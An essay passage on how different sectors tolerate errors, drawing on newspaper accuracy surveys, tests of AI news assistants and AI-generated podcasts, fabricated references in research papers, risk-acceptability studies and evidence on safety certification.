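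The largest such survey is Scott Maier's, from 2005. He sent 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers to people named in them, and 3,287 replied. They found at least one error in 61% of the stories. According to Porlezza and colleagues, who include Maier, sources found factual errors, such as wrong names, in 48% of the stories. The rest of the 61% had only "subjective" errors, such as missing context or exaggeration. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) therefore wrongly describes the full 61% as having factual inaccuracies.

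People who were unhappy with a story may have been more likely to reply. But even if every story without a reply was free of factual errors, about a third of the 4,800 stories had at least one factual error.

Sources also rated how serious each error was, from 1 (minor) to 7 (major):

| Factual error | Share of US stories | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 3.1 |
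| Wrong number | 12.9% | 2.8 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1 |
| Wrong address | 1.7% | 3.3 |

People minded a wrong date as much as a misquotation, possibly because a wrong date can bring 50 people to a locked hall and some misquotations change the wording only slightly. The averages also obscure the rare cases in which somebody loses a job over a misquotation.

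Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in 2008. Sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, although only 15% of the Italian sources replied. Sources and reporters often disagree about what counts as an error, a problem that a bank's count of trading losses doesn't have. A politician may call an accurate quotation wrong after seeing how it looks in print.

### About one flawed story in 50 gets a correction

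Maier also studied corrections at ten US newspapers. According to Slate, sources found factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. Most of the errors were minor, and an editor can't correct a mistake that nobody reports. But 130 sources told Maier they had asked for a correction, and the newspapers published only four in response.

In an article for the Nieman Foundation, Maier writes that 97% of reported errors went uncorrected. He adds that in the year he wrote the article, the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004.

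The number of corrections is a poor measure of accuracy. The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. A Slate columnist attributes the rise to the paper's efforts to get readers to report mistakes, not to worse reporting. If so, a publisher could lower its official error rate by ignoring readers' reports, without becoming more accurate.

The same problem affects research on AI fact-checkers. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) treats newspaper corrections as a representative sample of the kinds of mistakes people make. If newspapers correct only one flawed story in 50, those corrections probably include too many errors that were easy to prove or that upset someone persistent.

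Articles written by AI appear to contain more invented material than those written by people. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 articles that a detector had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human. It found at least one hallucinated, or made-up, claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. The 5% can't be compared directly with the error rate in Maier's survey, which was roughly ten times as high, because an outside reviewer can spot a made-up statistic but only the person quoted may know that a quotation is slightly wrong.

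### What the EBU and BBC found

Many people now get news from AI assistants, usually with no editor checking each answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four assistants in May and June 2025 for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which is still the main study of its kind. The EBU was citing its results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

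Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the broadcasters didn't choose them to be difficult. The journalists asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an accuracy issue as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

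| | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

The 45% depends heavily on one product, Gemini, which had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The average for the other three was about 34%. All four had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

Three assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death, and one of them gave the date he died in the same answer. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham were on strike, Perplexity made up two quotations and altered a third. Of the 1,053 answers that included quotations, 12% had a significant problem in the quotations.

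The study has no human comparison, but its appendix allows a rough one. Excluding the separate question on quotations, the journalists found significant inaccuracies in 464 answers and minor ones in another 840, together 48% of the answers. Maier's sources found a factual error in the same share of US newspaper stories.

That doesn't mean the assistants were as accurate as newspapers. A reporter has to find out what happened, often from people who disagree, while an assistant mostly has to summarise what reporters have already published. Its mistakes also add to any in the original articles. The judges differed too. Maier's were people in the stories, while the EBU's were journalists whose employers compete with AI assistants for readers. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one, but they could still have judged all four too harshly.

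The results are also out of date, since AI companies have replaced most of those models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025.

Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that NPR and the rating company NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got the facts right but made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate through poor judgement and missing context. A limit on factual errors wouldn't catch that, or many of the subjective errors that Maier's sources complained about.

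### A podcast that failed its tests

In December 2025, the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn its articles into audio for each listener. Tani (2025) obtained the results of the newspaper's own tests and reported them in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers marked each script as publishable or not, and in three rounds between 68% and 84% failed. The company's review concluded that small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much. It recommended launching anyway, with a label saying that the product was unfinished and could make errors.

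The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so the figures probably overstate the problem. But even if caution explained half the failures in the best round, a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. Staff found invented quotations, misattributed quotations, and cases where the podcast presented a source's opinion as the paper's own. Some in the newsroom said a human journalist could lose their job for such mistakes.

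The paper's product staff saw the errors as a normal part of testing a new feature, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. A spokesperson told Semafor that the podcast was a beta, or trial version, and that the company fully launches only products that succeed with customers. An invented quotation can harm the person it is attributed to, so this approach is less reasonable for a news podcast than for a crossword app, where a fault only annoys the people who volunteered to try it.

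The Post had measured a failure rate for a stated kind of output, which is unusual for a publisher, but it apparently had no limit that would have stopped the launch. Google's error budget works because the team agrees beforehand on what will happen if it exceeds the budget. At the Post, the people who wanted to launch could see the result before deciding whether it mattered.

NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that the app also advised listeners to check the podcast against its source material. Few people will do that while driving to work. Corrections are also harder because different listeners hear different scripts. A notice about a mistake in one script would be irrelevant to most listeners, and the Post would have to work out who had heard the mistake.

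Business Insider was more cautious, with human editors who oversaw AI-drafted stories and were responsible for reading each one before publication. At the time of Semafor's report, it had published fewer than a dozen of these stories, and one had needed a minor correction. That is far too few stories to estimate an error rate.

### References to papers that don't exist

Academic papers list the earlier work they rely on, and language models sometimes invent entries for these lists. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in The Lancet. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one invented reference:

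| Year | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. That sounds much less alarming than the same audit's figure of one paper in 277. AI may not be responsible for all the invented references, since some could be deliberate fraud. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the checking system's precision was 91%, so about one flag in 11 was a false alarm.

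Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. The other 1.6% had received some correction, close to the 1.9% that Maier found at newspapers. The journals had had less time to act, and investigating a paper takes longer than fixing a job title. But an invented reference is much easier to prove than a misquotation, because anyone can search for the title.

AI conferences have the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading conference, accepted in 2025. Those papers were about 1% of all the papers it accepted, and three to five experts had reviewed each one. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing an invented reference, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. Reviewers probably do much worse because they tend to skip the same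 part of the paper. If all four ignore the reference list, they catch no more invented references than one reviewer would, as with the aircraft inspections in which a model always misses the same cracks.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed invented references at a leading conference on computing education rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

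Ansari suggests that conferences check all references automatically when authors submit a paper. This would take little effort, and a program can look up whether a paper exists, which it can't do for most facts in a news story. But the checker needs a very low false-alarm rate. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in AI survey papers were suspect. When the researchers read the references from the original files, they found that about 0.14% were invented. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 14 invented ones, and a checker that wrongly flagged just 1% of the real ones would produce about 100 false alarms. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would mostly be rejecting the work of honest authors.

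### Rules that name a responsible person

Publishers' rules on AI mostly assign responsibility. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat AI output as unvetted source material. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, doesn't let authors list a chatbot as a co-author, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the work. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts AI-written text from its labelling rule if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility.

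These rules don't include an error rate, and naming a responsible person doesn't ensure that the person checks. In a 2026 case, the editors of a higher education journal, who would normally catch other people's mistakes, co-wrote an editorial with 31 references. At least nine of the references didn't exist or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

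Responsibility may have more effect when publishers risk being sued. A newspaper that knows its AI tool invents quotations and still publishes the output unchecked would find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care. Its own test results could become evidence against it, which gives publishers a reason not to run the tests.

### A date, a quotation, a libel and a dose

People sometimes conclude that publishing tolerates error. Maier's surveys support this for small mistakes, but publishers don't treat all mistakes alike, and they have good reason not to. Suppose that checking any fact costs $5 and always reveals a mistake. By the expected-loss rule, a publisher should then check whenever the expected harm is more than $5. With some invented figures for harm:

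| Mistake | Harm if published | Check if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in a concert review | $20 | 25% |
| Invented quotation | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| False accusation of fraud | $500,000 | 0.001% |
| Tenfold overdose in a medical handbook | $10 million | 0.00005% |

A newspaper that followed this rule would print a fair number of wrong dates and almost no false accusations. Its overall error rate would be a poor measure of how careful it was. If it replaced its reporters with a model that got every date right but invented one quotation in 100, it might make fewer errors in total but do more harm.

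Correction also works better for some of these mistakes than for others. If a concert review gives the wrong date, a correction the next day repairs nearly all the damage. A correction to a false accusation helps, but some readers will never see it. A correction is useless to a patient who has already taken ten times the right dose. A publisher can reasonably rely on later correction only if the harm is small or slow, which is also why airlines can allow an inspector to miss a small crack.

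If a doctor prescribes a wrong dose from a handbook, it may not reach the patient, because a pharmacist might question it. But if the pharmacist looks up the dose in the same handbook, the prescription will appear correct. The publisher therefore needs a checker who works from the original evidence.

American law gives publishers little reason to do this. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones they had picked. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. The court acknowledged that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, whose makers can be liable for a defect even if they were careful, but it considered a chart a technical tool, like a compass, and the encyclopedia more like a book on how to use one. A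 dosing table that a nurse follows line by line looks more like the chart, but a publisher could argue that it is still part of a book.

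## Are the differences reasoned or inherited?

A bank loses the right to use its own model for a trading desk if the desk's losses exceed the model's estimate on too many days, while a newspaper with factual errors in half its stories breaks no rule. Such differences may have good reasons, such as how easy the damage is to repair, but they may also be inherited from past accidents, court cases and the way each industry developed.

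| | Banking | Medicine | Aircraft maintenance | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A prediction too far from the outcome, or too many losses above the model's estimate | A wrong result for the condition the device is meant to find | Missing a flaw that the inspection schedule relies on finding | A false or misleading statement, though sources and reporters often disagree |
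| Who sets the limit | Usually the bank; supervisors for trading models | The maker and the regulator; the hospital for unreviewed software | The manufacturer and the aviation authority | Nobody in advance; editors and courts judge each case |
| When the error shows | The next day for trades, months later for loans, perhaps never for missed launderers | Months or years later, if at all | At a later inspection, or when the part fails | When somebody complains |
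| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, with money | Sometimes, if treatment starts in time | Yes, until the part fails | A wrong date, yes; an overdose, no |
| Who bears the loss | The bank, then depositors, their insurer or taxpayers; also borrowers it wrongly refuses | The patient | Passengers and crew | The person in the story, or the reader |
| Can anyone price the loss? | Mostly | Partly | Repairs, yes; deaths, only by convention | Roughly, in court |
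| Human yardstick | Often none, because the model's predictions can be compared with results | Specialists or current practice | An inspector with approved equipment | A careful reporter or editor |

### Severity

People accept fewer errors when the errors do more harm, which partly explains the differences between fields. For example, airlines worry more about cracks than newspapers do about concert dates. But harm doesn't explain why medicine accepts more risk than aviation, since errors in both can kill.

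Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, compared how often various activities end in catastrophe. They took rates from earlier publications and expressed them per exposure, such as one operation or one flight:

| Activity | Approximate risk of death or catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Repairing complex heart defects in children | 1 in 100 |
| Surgery as a whole | 1 in 10,000 |
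| Small charter airlines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large chemical companies | 1 in 100,000 |
| Anaesthesia for healthy patients | 1 in a million |
| Large airlines | 1 in a million |

These figures are rough because civil airlines count accidents per departure, air forces count them per flight hour, and some of the medical rates come from local estimates. Amalberti and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking more than on the exact values. The rates also measure actual deaths, which may be far fewer than a regulator would tolerate.

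Even so, a 100-fold gap between surgery and large airlines is hard to dismiss. The gap exists partly because surgical patients are already ill, so cancelling a risky operation may be more dangerous than going ahead. If an airline cancels a flight because of a storm, the passengers just arrive late.

But illness is a less convincing explanation for the gap between surgeons and anaesthetists, who treat the same patients in the same room. The comparison is a little unfair because the anaesthesia figure covers only healthy patients. Amalberti and colleagues think working practices matter a great deal. Patients often choose a surgeon by name and expect the result to depend on that choice, whereas few passengers know or care who is flying the plane. Airlines and anaesthetists have standardised their work so that one qualified person can replace another. Surgery may be harder to standardise, but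 some of its risk probably comes from the profession's attachment to individual skill.

### Choice and benefit

Perhaps people accept more risk when they choose it themselves. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this from accident statistics. He assumed that society had found roughly the right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so he could infer from past death rates what people considered acceptable.

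*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes the two best-known results. The public seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones, and acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as risky and still be acceptable.

Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same data and found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the 6th power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then justify 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. He valued another, electricity, at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that a different method gives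 about $100. Their two curves also cross, so the 1,000-fold ratio can't hold at every level of benefit.

Whether people choose to take a risk doesn't explain the differences between the four sectors well either. A person wrongly accused of fraud by a newspaper never agreed to be in the story, yet publishers have no error limit. Airline passengers choose to fly, yet airlines have some of the strictest limits anywhere. Passengers don't choose how well the plane is maintained, but that doesn't distinguish them from patients, who don't choose how well a hospital maintains its scanners.

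Death rates also can't show whether people are happy with the risks they face. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues therefore asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Some rated the benefits and others the risks. All then said how much safer each activity needed to be, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be acceptable. If an activity scored 50 for risk and needed to be five times safer, its acceptable risk was 10.

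Participants considered most current risks too high. They accepted somewhat more risk from activities with greater benefits, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that voluntariness, familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe all affect which risks people accept.

In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online. *What makes risk acceptable* (2016) reported that people still ranked the risks in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83), but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Participants thought commercial aviation could be slightly riskier, while surgery should be about three times safer. They accepted roughly three times as much risk for aviation as for surgery.

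I would not set a limit from these answers, and neither should a regulator, because participants often disagreed, and they rated risk on a relative scale rather than per flight or operation.

 
They do suggest that public demand isn't what makes airlines so much safer than surgeons.

Slovic and colleagues mention deeper objections to this kind of survey. Some critics thought it ignored the social processes that determine which risks people fear, and others thought arguments about risk were really about who decides and who gets hurt. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify any socially acceptable threshold.

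### Where a safety regulator got its numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has nevertheless published general figures for the risk of death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these guidelines for one person's risk in a year:

- 1 in 1,000 is the most that workers should normally face.
- 1 in 10,000 is the most that anyone should impose on a member of the public.
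- Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable.

Between the upper and lower figures, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable.

These figures apply to many industries. When HSE explained them in a document on nuclear power stations, it started from the risks people already tolerated rather than from first principles. About 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE then decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter. For new nuclear stations it chose 1 in 100,000, partly because designers could achieve it.

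Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours also began with past accident rates. Basing a limit on past rates is a sensible way to stop safety from getting worse, but it turns past practice into a standard. If Britain had employed as many people in fishing as in construction, the same method might have given it a looser limit.

Public concern often matters more than numerical limits. HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

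HSE also treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit came from Canvey Island, a group of industrial sites on the Thames whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reports that later HSE guidance extends the limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 500 has to be ten times rarer. The limit per person doesn't become stricter when people die together. On this approach, the size of an air crash wouldn't justify giving each passenger 100 times as much protection as a surgical patient.

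Stanley and colleagues point out that HSE's figures aren't law and that companies often misuse them. One mistake is to use a limit on a person's total risk as the limit for a single hazard. A worker who faces ten hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, has a total risk of about 1 in 100. A hospital could make the same mistake with AI. If it uses ten models on each patient and lets each model seriously harm one patient in 10,000, it has accepted serious harm to about one in 1,000.

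### Reasons that would survive a fresh start

If people had to set every limit again, with no knowledge of past accidents or existing law, they would still care whether an error could be undone. A nurse can't take back an overdose the way a bank can refund an overcharge.

Publishing doesn't fit this explanation well, because newspapers rely on corrections even for false accusations that a correction can't fully repair. Some of this leniency is justified, because a regulator with the power to close newspapers that make too many errors could use it to silence critics. That reason is much weaker for a table of drug doses.

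They would also ask how many chances remain to catch an error. Airlines can accept a 10% miss rate partly because later inspections may catch a missed crack, and partly because dangerous cracks are rare. If one aircraft in 1,000 develops a crack that would kill 200 people, three independent inspections at that miss rate reduce the expected loss to one death per 5,000 aircraft. An acceptable miss rate therefore depends partly on how common the defect is.

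Finally, they would consider what people lose by refusing the tool. In the eye-screening example, existing care found about 37 cases in 100, so a system that tested everyone would find more if its sensitivity was above 37%. But if every patient already saw a doctor who found 73% of cases, a system that replaced the doctor would need a sensitivity above 73%. The disease and the software are the same, yet the minimum is twice as high. (Both minimums would rise if some patients ignored their referrals.)

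Regulators may give this loss too little weight. *Risk within Reason* argues that society often worries too much about the risks of acting and too little about the risks of not acting. A patient who goes blind after a machine's wrong result has someone to blame, while one who goes blind without ever having had an eye test may not.

### What the sectors inherited

Some limits are hard to explain except as a response to a particular accident. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, England. Three years later, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people. HSE notes that the historic risk of death was low, and that governments normally reserve licensing for much more dangerous work, such as making explosives.

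The reaction to an accident can also increase a different kind of error. In the 1980s, many French patients caught HIV from transfusions because the authorities were slow to test donated blood. Amalberti and colleagues describe how France then added dozens of controls. Infections became much rarer, but donations fell, doctors used less blood, and severe anaemia returned after almost disappearing.

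A strong reaction to an accident can be reasonable. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 killed nobody immediately, but it transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people react to what an accident reveals about future ones as well as to the number of deaths. If a small accident exposes a fault in every reactor of the same type, a big response makes sense. The response becomes a problem when it outlasts the fault. Amalberti and colleagues found that European aviation regulators were adding more than 200 rules and guidance documents a year while the accident rate stayed flat, and that nobody removed the old ones.

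Liability rules are also inherited. American courts have treated an aeronautical chart as a product, but not an encyclopedia of mushrooms, although a mistake in either can kill a reader who trusts it. People writing the rules from scratch would probably base liability on how readers use the information, not on whether it resembles a compass or a book.

Industry structure matters too. Amalberti and colleagues report that French companies with fewer than 50 employees, including makers of cheese and fireworks, had a risk of catastrophe higher than 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in a million for large food manufacturers. Customers of a small dairy need no less protection, but small companies may find it harder to standardise their work.

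A difference can depend on history and still be reasonable. HSE advises against most new housing near chemical plants if residents would face a risk of death above 10 in a million a year, but is less strict about existing homes. Refusing planning permission is much cheaper than altering a neighbourhood. A hospital could similarly demand more from a model it is thinking of buying than from one it already uses. This makes sense only if refusing the new model does little harm, which isn't true for a clinic whose patients would otherwise go without eye tests.

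### The spread within a sector

Industry averages hide how much risk varies within each industry. In Amalberti and colleagues' figures, repairing a child's complex heart defect is about 10,000 times as risky as anaesthesia for a healthy patient. The gap between surgery as a whole and large airlines is much smaller, at about 100 times, which is also the gap between small charter airlines and large ones.

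The heart operation's high risk may well be justified, because the child could die without it. Other differences are harder to defend. Amalberti and colleagues cite a report that combining liposuction with a tummy tuck was ten times as deadly in clinics as in hospitals. The operation and its benefit are the same in both places.

Activities under the same limit can have very different results, which is an important weakness in these comparisons. HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 covers both construction workers and service workers, but the service workers' risk in 1999/2000 was about 18 times lower. A wide spread in deaths therefore doesn't prove that anyone set different limits.

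The rules for AI provide more direct evidence, and they vary just as much:

| Sector | A stricter arrangement | A looser one |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Supervisors count a trading model's exceptions | The bank chooses the threshold for its loan model |
| Medicine | The FDA reviews a system that diagnoses eye disease | A hospital judges decision support that needs no review |
| Aircraft maintenance | Certain flight-control failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours | One inspection may miss 10% of detectable cracks |
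| Publishing | A lawyer checks an accusation before publication | The paper corrects a concert date afterwards |

A bank's loan model is more like unreviewed hospital software than like the bank's own trading model, at least in who sets the limit. The aviation figures use different units, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless, but the safeguards do differ in how much each has to achieve by itself.

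Banking and publishing lack comparable death rates. The earlier examples use invented figures, so they can only illustrate how large the spread could be. In those examples, a missed money launderer did 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, while a bad loan cost only nine times as much as a wrongly refused one. In publishing, the thresholds for checking a concert date and a drug dose differed by a factor of 500,000.

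### Limits for sectors or for uses

Supporters of sector rules correctly predicted that sectors would disagree about what counts as an error. A missed case of glaucoma isn't an error for a system that screens only for diabetic eye disease, and a single loss above a trading model's estimate isn't an error either, so people who know each sector's work have to define its errors.

It doesn't follow that each sector should have its own limit. Publishers print both drug doses and concert listings, and a single limit for both would either be too strict for them to print the listings or loose enough to allow dosing errors that would kill patients. HSE similarly warns that requiring the best available technology everywhere could force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. Sector regulators can avoid this problem by setting different limits for different uses, but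 then the limit depends mostly on the use rather than the sector.

The evidence therefore fits error limits set by use better than limits set by sector. This is awkward for regulators, who would have to treat similar uses alike even in different industries. If a nurse can follow the same dosing table in a book or an app, the acceptable error rate should be the same for both unless someone can point to a relevant difference, such as the app being able to warn about an impossible dose.

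The definition of a use also has to include who would otherwise do the job, what checks come later and how often there is something to find. "Screening for diabetic eye disease" isn't specific enough, because the minimum sensitivity in the example doubled when patients already had regular examinations.

Researchers could test this by collecting, say, 50 error limits in use in each sector and converting them into the expected harm per 1,000 cases after later checks. They could then see whether the sector still helps predict the limit after accounting for how reversible the harm is, how many checks remain and what people would lose without the tool. If it doesn't, the differences are mostly reasoned. Otherwise, the differences could be inherited, or the researchers could have left out a relevant fact. Limits that changed after a famous accident or lawsuit, even though the technical risk stayed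 the same, would suggest inheritance.

The main obstacle is that few organisations disclose their error limits, and many publishers have none. A cheaper experiment would describe the same use to bankers, doctors, aircraft engineers and editors without naming the industry, and ask each group how many errors it would accept. If their answers were close, it would be hard to argue that the sectors need different limits for that use.

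## Does evidence gathered in general hold for a particular use?

Even if regulators set separate error limits for each use, most buyers have little evidence of how well a system performs in their own use. They have a supplier's certificate or the results of a test on somebody else's documents.

Suppose a company sells a language model that summarises documents. In the company's tests, 1% of the summaries contain an invented statement, or 10 in 1,000. Four customers buy it:

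- A bank uses it for credit memos, which loan officers read before deciding whether to lend.
- A hospital uses it for discharge letters, which tell a patient's own doctor what happened and which drugs to continue.
- An aircraft repair shop uses it for work cards, which list the steps of a job for a mechanic.
- A publisher uses it for short news items.

### Ten errors in four workplaces

Assume for now that the 1% holds for all four. The number of errors that reach a decision still depends on who checks the summaries. The detection rates in this table are assumptions, and a real workplace could be much better or worse:

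| | First check (assumed) | Second check (assumed) | Errors that reach a decision, per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit memo | Analyst catches 60% | Loan officer catches 50% of the rest | 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Discharge letter | Hospital doctor catches 50% | Patient's own doctor catches 40% of the rest | 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Work card | Engineer catches 90% | Second engineer catches 80% of the rest | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
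| News item | Editor catches 70% | None before publication | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |

The same model lets through 15 times as many errors at the hospital as at the repair shop. Customers can't tell from the supplier's 1% figure how good their own checks are, or what happens when those checks fail.

The checks can also change once the model is in use. A doctor who signs 20 letters a week sees an invented statement about once every five weeks, which makes it easy to stop looking. If the supplier halves the error rate and the doctor then stops checking, five errors per 1,000 letters still leave the hospital, the same as before.

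### What a certificate predicts

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the supplier's processes, so it helps these customers only if companies with good processes make fewer errors. Researchers have tested this idea on workplace safety and hospitals, but these studies did not cover AI.

The most encouraging result concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard that requires procedures but no particular accident rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries. It compares how injuries changed at certified workplaces and at similar uncertified ones, and estimates that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. It also finds that the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones.

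A buyer can benefit from both effects, since a certificate that merely attracts careful companies still helps to identify them. A regulator thinking of making certificates compulsory should count only the 20% reduction, because careless companies would then have to get certified too. If the same reduction applied to invented statements, they would fall from 10 to 8 in 1,000. That is useful, but small compared with the differences a buyer might find by testing two suppliers.

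Selection can also work the other way. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a survey of 5,147 Spanish companies:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, where the certified companies did worse. But these figures are averages of each company's own rate, so a single death at a certified company with five employees would add about 0.1 to the certified average, and five such deaths would account for the whole gap.

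Certificates were also more common in sectors with more accidents. In building, one of the most dangerous sectors, certified companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at other companies. But the certified builders were bigger, and bigger companies tended to have fewer accidents. Once sector and size were accounted for, there was only a weak link between certification and fewer minor accidents. An AI certificate could similarly attract developers whose products worry their customers most.

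South Korean evidence is inconclusive. In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) compared 652 pairs of factories, matched by features such as size. One factory in each pair was certified under ISO 45001, the successor to OHSAS 18001. Certified factories scored higher for management commitment and worker participation, as rated by their own safety representatives, but did not differ significantly in injuries or deaths. Joo and Baek suggest that companies often use the certificate as a symbol. However, certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries a year, 27% fewer than the 0.33 at the others, and the study was too imprecise to distinguish an effect as large as the American one from no effect.

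Injury rates fell faster at Canadian companies certified under a safety programme called COR than at other companies, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*. The result was similar when researchers matched companies by size, industry and insurance premium. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) studied a scheme that pays companies as they make progress, and found some reduction in injuries, but only in certain kinds of companies.

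#### Hospitals with and without accreditation

Most American hospitals pay a private body, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect and accredit them. State inspectors review the others. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) compared the two groups using records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. Healthcare Dive reports that 10.2% of medical patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at the others. For surgical patients, the figure was 2.4% in both groups.

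Even that small difference may not come from accreditation. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told reporters that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (Advisory Board, 2018). But every hospital in the study had some outside inspection, so the results can't show what would happen without any.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that studies of accreditation should measure the outcomes it is meant to improve. He counts 135 of 170 published analyses in favour of accreditation or certification. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes; 15 reported benefits and five reported none. These tallies deserve some caution because weak studies count as much as strong ones and journals may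 be less likely to publish null results.

Results seem to depend a good deal on how a study is designed. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020) found fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after hospitals gained accreditation, but treatment may have been improving anyway. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) compared trends at accredited hospitals with those at other hospitals, and found no significant benefit and possibly more deaths.

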